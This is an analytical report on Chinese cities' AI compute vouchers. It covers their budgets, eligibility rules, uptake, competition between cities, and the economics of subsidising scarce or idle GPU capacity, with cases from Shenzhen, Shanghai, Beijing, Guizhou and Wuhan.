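National policy encourages eastern companies to use cheaper data centres in the west, but local vouchers can work against this. Suppose a Shenzhen company can rent the same computing for 10 million yuan from a listed local provider or for 7 million from an unlisted one in Inner Mongolia. A voucher for half the contract cuts the local bill to 5 million, so the company chooses the local provider. The company saves 2 million yuan, but Shenzhen spends 5 million, and the computing costs 3 million more in total than it would have in Inner Mongolia.

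The western supplier could avoid this problem by opening a Shenzhen branch and joining the list. It is unclear whether its machines could stay in Inner Mongolia. Shenzhen's guide doesn't explicitly require them to be in the city, but it does require a "basis" (基础) for providing AI computing services there, which could mean local hardware or just staff and a network connection.

A cluster of 128 GPU servers in Gui'an New Area, a data-centre hub in Guizhou, already serves Shenzhen from about 1,000 kilometres inland. It belongs to the second phase of an AI service platform for the east of the city, and its stated purpose is to improve the supply of computing in Longgang district. The district government's website carries a request for quotations to run the cluster. The contractor would keep engineers on duty in the data centre day and night, and three more would work at customers' offices, fine-tuning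 models and adapting software.

The cluster is probably large enough for Shenzhen's list. The contractor must supply a spare server with eight GPUs, each rated at 4.5 petaflops or more at 16-bit precision. If the other servers match it, the cluster has 1,024 GPUs and about 4,600 petaflops, more than 15 times the minimum. Manufacturers sometimes quote peak speeds that ordinary programs can't reach, but even half that figure would be well above the minimum.

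For a Shenzhen company to spend a voucher there, the operator would need the telecom licence and a place on the city's list, as well as a large enough cluster. The request for quotations does not mention vouchers and refers to the cluster's owner only as "our company" (我司). Its publication on the district's website suggests a link with the local government but doesn't establish that the company is state-owned.

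The platform's hardware also shows that a local government's involvement reveals little about which chips a platform uses. The Gui'an cluster uses Nvidia network switches, and its engineers must be able to adapt software to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which suggests that the GPUs are Nvidia's too. The August 2026 procurement form for the fourth phase instead specifies ten AI servers with Chinese central processors, which would add at least 22 petaflops. The accompanying requirements describe this phase as part of a computing supply for the whole of Shenzhen.

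Guizhou's own vouchers support the national programme more directly, because companies elsewhere can claim them. About 270 organisations had received the subsidy by August 2026, and more than 90% of them were from other provinces, according to Guizhou Radio and Television's *从一家企业的跃迁，看贵州算力优势支撑词元变现* (2026). The western province is using the subsidy to attract customers, while Shenzhen helps its own companies rent from suppliers on its list.

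Some of these customers go to intermediaries. Suanjia, a computing service company in Guizhou, connects 11 computing centres across the country that together have more than 10,000 AI chips. Nearly 90% of its business customers come from places with high demand, such as Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing. Its general manager told the broadcaster that its prices could be as low as about half the market average, and credited its scheduling software, the vouchers, and Guizhou's cheap electricity and cool climate. With several factors lowering prices, it is hard to tell how many customers came because of the vouchers.

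The central government is trying to make suppliers easier to find nationwide. In September 2026 the China Computing Power Conference released a first list of affordable computing services for small companies, including AI computing and access to models, as Cailian Press reported in *首批普惠算力赋能中小企业发展服务清单发布* (2026). A supplier on the list still needs Shenzhen's approval before it can accept the city's vouchers.

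A fully connected national network is much further away. In July 2026, Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, described three stages, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first is a shared database, which already covers about 70% of the country's computing resources. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs within companies and between partners. Jobs would move freely between suppliers, without users knowing where they run, only in the last stage, which Gao expects to take one or two decades. A voucher tied to a local list would be hard to use on such a network, because the user would not know in advance which data centre would do the work.

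## How much money has been offered and used, and to what effect

Chinese cities have announced well over a billion yuan for compute vouchers, but there is little public information about how much they have paid. Press reports often confuse four amounts: the budget a city announces, the value of the vouchers it grants to particular users, the money it later pays for redeemed vouchers, and the extra computing that users rent because of the subsidy.

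Suppose Shenzhen pays 4 million yuan towards a company's 8-million-yuan computing bill. If the company would have rented just as much without the voucher, the city's money produced no extra computing. If the company could have afforded only 4 million yuan's worth, the voucher doubled what it used.

### Money announced

Almost every available figure is a budget. Shanghai's is the largest, but two sources give different amounts. In *当算力变成消费券*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Shu Shu (2026) puts the city's compute vouchers at 600 million yuan (about $89 million) a year. GMT8 Press, reporting from an investment conference in March 2026, put them at 1 billion yuan (about $148 million) a year. The higher figure may include the model and corpus vouchers, which Shanghai's 2026 notice lists separately. Or the budget may have grown, and Shu Shu, writing in June, may have repeated an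 old number.

In February 2025 the head of Shenzhen's AI office said that the city and its districts would raise 4.5 billion yuan (about $625 million) that year. Huanqiu reported that the money was for AI policies in general, including training, model and corpus vouchers and subsidies for putting AI to use. But Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) introduced it in English as money to cover up to 60% of companies' computing costs, so a reader could easily mistake the whole sum for a compute subsidy.

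A better estimate for the training voucher is 500 million yuan a year, a ninth of that total. Qin reported in *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City's AI Sector* in December 2024 that Shenzhen would spend this much to lower the cost of developing and training models. The city set aside another 100 million for applying models and 50 million for data. Qin doesn't use the name "training voucher", but the purpose matches, and Shenzhen's 2025 application guide cites the city's 2024 AI measures as its basis.

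No total is available for Beijing's four-track scheme, but the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, often called E-Town, has its own voucher budget. E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) puts it at 100 million yuan a year, with refunds of up to 30% of a company's chip rental, capped at 20 million yuan. Five companies claiming the maximum would use up the year's budget. The cap matches the 20 million yuan that the Global Times reported for Beijing in August 2026, so that figure probably came from E-Town.

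| Place | Announced budget (yuan) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million or 1 billion a year | Compute vouchers, perhaps with model and corpus vouchers in the higher figure |
| Shenzhen | 500 million a year | Developing and training models |
| Guiyang | 140 million | Compute vouchers, from April 2026 |
| Wuhan | 100 million | Compute vouchers |
| Beijing E-Town | 100 million a year | Compute vouchers |
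| Xiamen | Up to 50 million a year | AI computing subsidies |
| Jiang'an district, Wuhan | 10 million a year | Compute vouchers |

The figures for Guiyang, Wuhan and Jiang'an come from Shu Shu, who does not say whether Guiyang and Wuhan will offer the same amount every year. If they do, the budgets in the table total 1.5 to 1.9 billion yuan a year.

The budgets in the table are small compared with what Chinese customers spend on computing. CAICT's 2026 report estimates that the market for AI computing services exceeded 130 billion yuan in 2025. About 50 billion of this was consumer services, such as computers that people use over the internet, which compute vouchers don't cover. The budgets equal about 2% of the remaining 80 billion. The table leaves out many cities and provinces, but even three times its total would be about 7%.

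### Vouchers granted and redeemed

There is no known total for vouchers granted or redeemed in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing, and no known list of recipients. Such lists may exist, since Shenzhen publishes its proposed awards for public comment.

Shenzhen has held regular redemption rounds. The guide for the third round of 2025 covers computing delivered from 31 July 2024 to the end of September 2025, and the guide for the first round of 2026 extends the period to 12 April 2026. The guides show that providers could claim money, but not how much they received.

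A complete count may not be possible until 2027, because vouchers from Shenzhen's October 2025 application round can pay for computing delivered up to the end of 2026, and providers may redeem the last of them after that. Unredeemed vouchers count towards the next year's limit, so a company that received the full 10 million yuan in 2025 but had redeemed only 6 million could apply for at most 6 million more in 2026. This rule suggests officials expected some vouchers to remain unused at the end of each year.

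Guizhou's count of about 270 recipients is one of the few public figures on uptake, but it gives little indication of how much money they received. The total would be about 27 million yuan if they averaged 100,000 yuan each, and about 270 million if they averaged 1 million.

### Extra computing

No public study compares voucher users with similar companies that did not receive vouchers, so it is hard to tell how much of the computing power voucher users would have rented anyway.

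The timing of some schemes gives reason to doubt their effect. Beijing's 2026 round covers computing delivered from September 2025, so some users had finished their work before the guide came out. In Shanghai, Qingpu district opened applications on 1 October 2026 for computing that companies had rented in September. Qingpu's *来不及解释了，快上车* (2026) tells readers to find their September bills, and offers up to 30% of the cost of computing for research and development, capped at 15 million yuan a year.

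A refund can still influence a company that expects it. If Qingpu had announced the policy long before September, a start-up might have rented more chips that month, expecting to get 30% back. A company that first heard of the subsidy in October would have rented the same amount without it, though it could spend the refund on more computing later.

Some evaluations may follow, because the Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission's rules require officials to monitor and evaluate the spending every year. The province's finance department is to use its own evaluations when it revises the policy. The rules took effect in August 2026, so there will not be a full year of results before August 2027. An evaluation that only adds up the subsidised contracts would include computing that companies would have bought anyway.

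### Cities bidding against each other

A Liaowang investigation published in May 2026 found large differences in what cities offer to attract AI companies with cheap computing. A company can receive up to 10 million yuan a year in one southern city but only 1 million in a north-eastern provincial capital. Some places also let companies combine support from several levels of government. In Beijing, for example, a company in the industry and software track might get 20% from the city and 30% from E-Town, if E-Town's rules allow it. Together these would reach Beijing's 50% limit on support from all levels.

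Local officials in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, told the magazine Liaowang that they knew AI policy should suit local conditions but feared being left behind as neighbouring cities raised their subsidies. One manufacturing city in the delta had little local demand for computing but introduced vouchers to match its neighbours, then couldn't give all of them away. Liaowang doesn't name the city or say how many vouchers were left over. Its account is evidence that a scheme can fail to find enough users, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

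Vouchers may also draw companies that contribute little to the place that pays them. One official worried that some companies were opening branches just to collect the subsidy, and said that cities rushing to attract business found it hard to tell which companies would help local industry. An official at another city's development and reform commission described AI companies that took government money and then failed or disappeared, leaving few assets to recover.

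These accounts come mostly from unnamed officials, and Liaowang gives no total for the money lost. Shu Shu adds that audit reports in several places have warned of companies registering in places where they don't operate and inflating their token use to claim subsidies. A token voucher may be easier to abuse than a chip-rental voucher, since a simple program can send a model pointless requests continuously.

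Subsidies influence where some companies go. The head of a Jiangsu software company told Liaowang that Shanghai had offered the company a computing subsidy and found it a computing partner, with which it set up a joint venture. But a company that designs software for making chips moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai because of the city's industry and its support for the trial projects the company needed, according to its deputy general manager, Yao Feng. Yao said that companies needed opportunities more than computing policies.

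Several of the officials and business people Liaowang interviewed wanted governments to put less money into computing and more into real uses for AI. Governments could, for example, pay for a trial in a factory or hospital and help others copy it if it works. A company with a paying customer can cover its own computing bill, but a voucher does not create demand for the company's product. The officials wanted cities to check whether their schemes worked and were still needed, and the central government to monitor how much computing was in use, but they did not call for an end to vouchers.

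Since then Shanghai has kept its vouchers but paid more attention to how the computing is used. The Development and Reform Commission's August 2026 plan still promotes compute, model and corpus vouchers, according to Yicai. That month the city's Commission of Economy and Informatization proposed attracting companies with both computing and real projects, according to Yicai's *上海：创新算力要素市场化改革* (2026). It also wants to explore exchanging computing for shares in a company, which could give the investor a return if the company succeeds.

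Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for its AI policies, including 10 million for compute vouchers and another 10 million for projects that demonstrate how AI can be used.

### Access for small companies

Jiang'an's compute voucher also excludes the companies that most need it. To apply, a company must have had revenue of at least 5 million yuan (about $740,000) in the previous year or have a team of at least 20 people, according to Shu Shu. The article cites the scheme's detailed rules and interviews with founders, and concludes that most teams of fewer than ten people can't apply. Yet the district spends 5 million yuan a year on a community for one-person AI companies.

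Jiang'an's voucher works only on a local computing platform. Founders also complained that this platform was less compatible with common AI software than their usual cloud service, so the cost of moving their software could cancel out the saving.

Eligibility thresholds vary widely among the other schemes. Shenzhen requires at least 500,000 yuan a year in computing rentals, and the Beijing bureau's guide requires contracts worth at least 20 million yuan for its industry and software track. E-Town's guide sets no minimum contract, but the zone doesn't pay refunds below 10,000 yuan, which at the 30% rate means a bill of about 33,000 yuan. Wuhan's city-level voucher is open even to individuals working in its communities for one-person companies.

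Beijing's compute innovation voucher for small technology companies covers up to 25% of a contract, Beijing Youth Daily reported. A company can use up to 200,000 yuan of vouchers a year, or 500,000 if it is based in an approved incubator. At 25%, a contract of 800,000 yuan uses up the lower limit, so the voucher suits small projects. A company can collect the voucher online before it rents computing power, as long as that batch hasn't run out, but every project must pass an expert review. It is too early to tell whether small companies will use the voucher.

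### Lower costs and scarce chips

The main argument for vouchers is that they reduce the cost of starting an AI company. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that they complement China's data-centre programme, which increases the supply of computing, by helping companies pay for it. New centres could gain customers, and start-ups could try ideas they couldn't otherwise afford. But the institute doubts that every city can keep paying, especially inland cities whose vouchers bring no quick economic return.

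Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said in 2024 that vouchers make computing cheaper but "won't help with the scarcity of the resources", according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing 'vouchers' to its underpowered start-ups*. Whether he is right depends on whether there are idle chips to rent.

Suppose a data centre charges 10 yuan to rent one chip for an hour, and the city pays half. If the centre has idle chips, it has little reason to raise its price, so the user pays 5 yuan. A start-up with 1 million yuan to spend can rent 200,000 hours instead of 100,000, and the centre earns money from chips that were idle.

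Now suppose that every chip is rented, no more are available, and every buyer has a voucher. At 5 yuan an hour, companies want more hours than the centres can supply, so they bid against each other. They were willing to pay 10 yuan before the voucher, so the price can rise towards 20, at which point each user again pays 10 and the city pays the other 10. The centre keeps the city's money as extra income, and nobody gets any more computing.

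| Yuan per chip-hour | No voucher | Idle chips | Fixed supply, every buyer subsidised |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| City pays | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Data centre receives | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With a 30% subsidy, the price could rise to about 14.3 yuan, since 70% of that is 10.

For advanced chips, 2026 looks more like the case of fixed supply. China Securities Journal's *腾讯汤道生* (2026) quotes Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, as saying in June that the company did not have enough computing power and that no chipmaker could meet demand. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy enough GPUs. If a company of Tencent's size can't get more chips, a small data centre is unlikely to find many just because vouchers let it charge more. Yang's *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (2026) includes a July interview in which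 Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads, also said demand exceeded supply. Dong has an interest in saying so because his company sells chips, but Tencent, which buys them, also described a shortage.

Prices are still unlikely to double, because most buyers have no voucher. If the supply of chips were fixed and users added the whole 1.5 to 1.9 billion yuan to what businesses already spend, the average price would rise by only about 2%. More likely, a start-up with a voucher would outbid one without, which may suit a city that wants to help its own companies. Prices could rise further where a voucher works only with a few local suppliers, since many of their customers would have one. Limits on each company's subsidy weaken the effect, because a company that has reached its limit pays full price for further computing.

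China also has idle AI chips in 2026. Xia Lixue, the head of Infinigence AI, told China Securities Journal that the country's AI computing centres use less than 60% of their capacity on average. His company sells software that pools different kinds of chips, so he benefits when people see idle capacity as a problem. Vouchers for idle chips could increase computing use if the chips suit the users' work.

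Some chips sit idle even though customers are renting them. Fang Lei, the chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told the newspaper that most customers rarely use more than 20% of the GPU capacity they rent for a single purpose, unless they develop foundation models. DataCanvas charges customers for the computing they use, so he also has a commercial interest in making this point. A chip that costs 10 yuan an hour and works 20% of the time costs 50 yuan per hour of work. A 50% voucher would cut this to 25 yuan. Keeping the chip busy 40% of the time would achieve the same reduction at no cost to the city, but a voucher that also covers idle hours gives the customer less reason to keep the chip busy.
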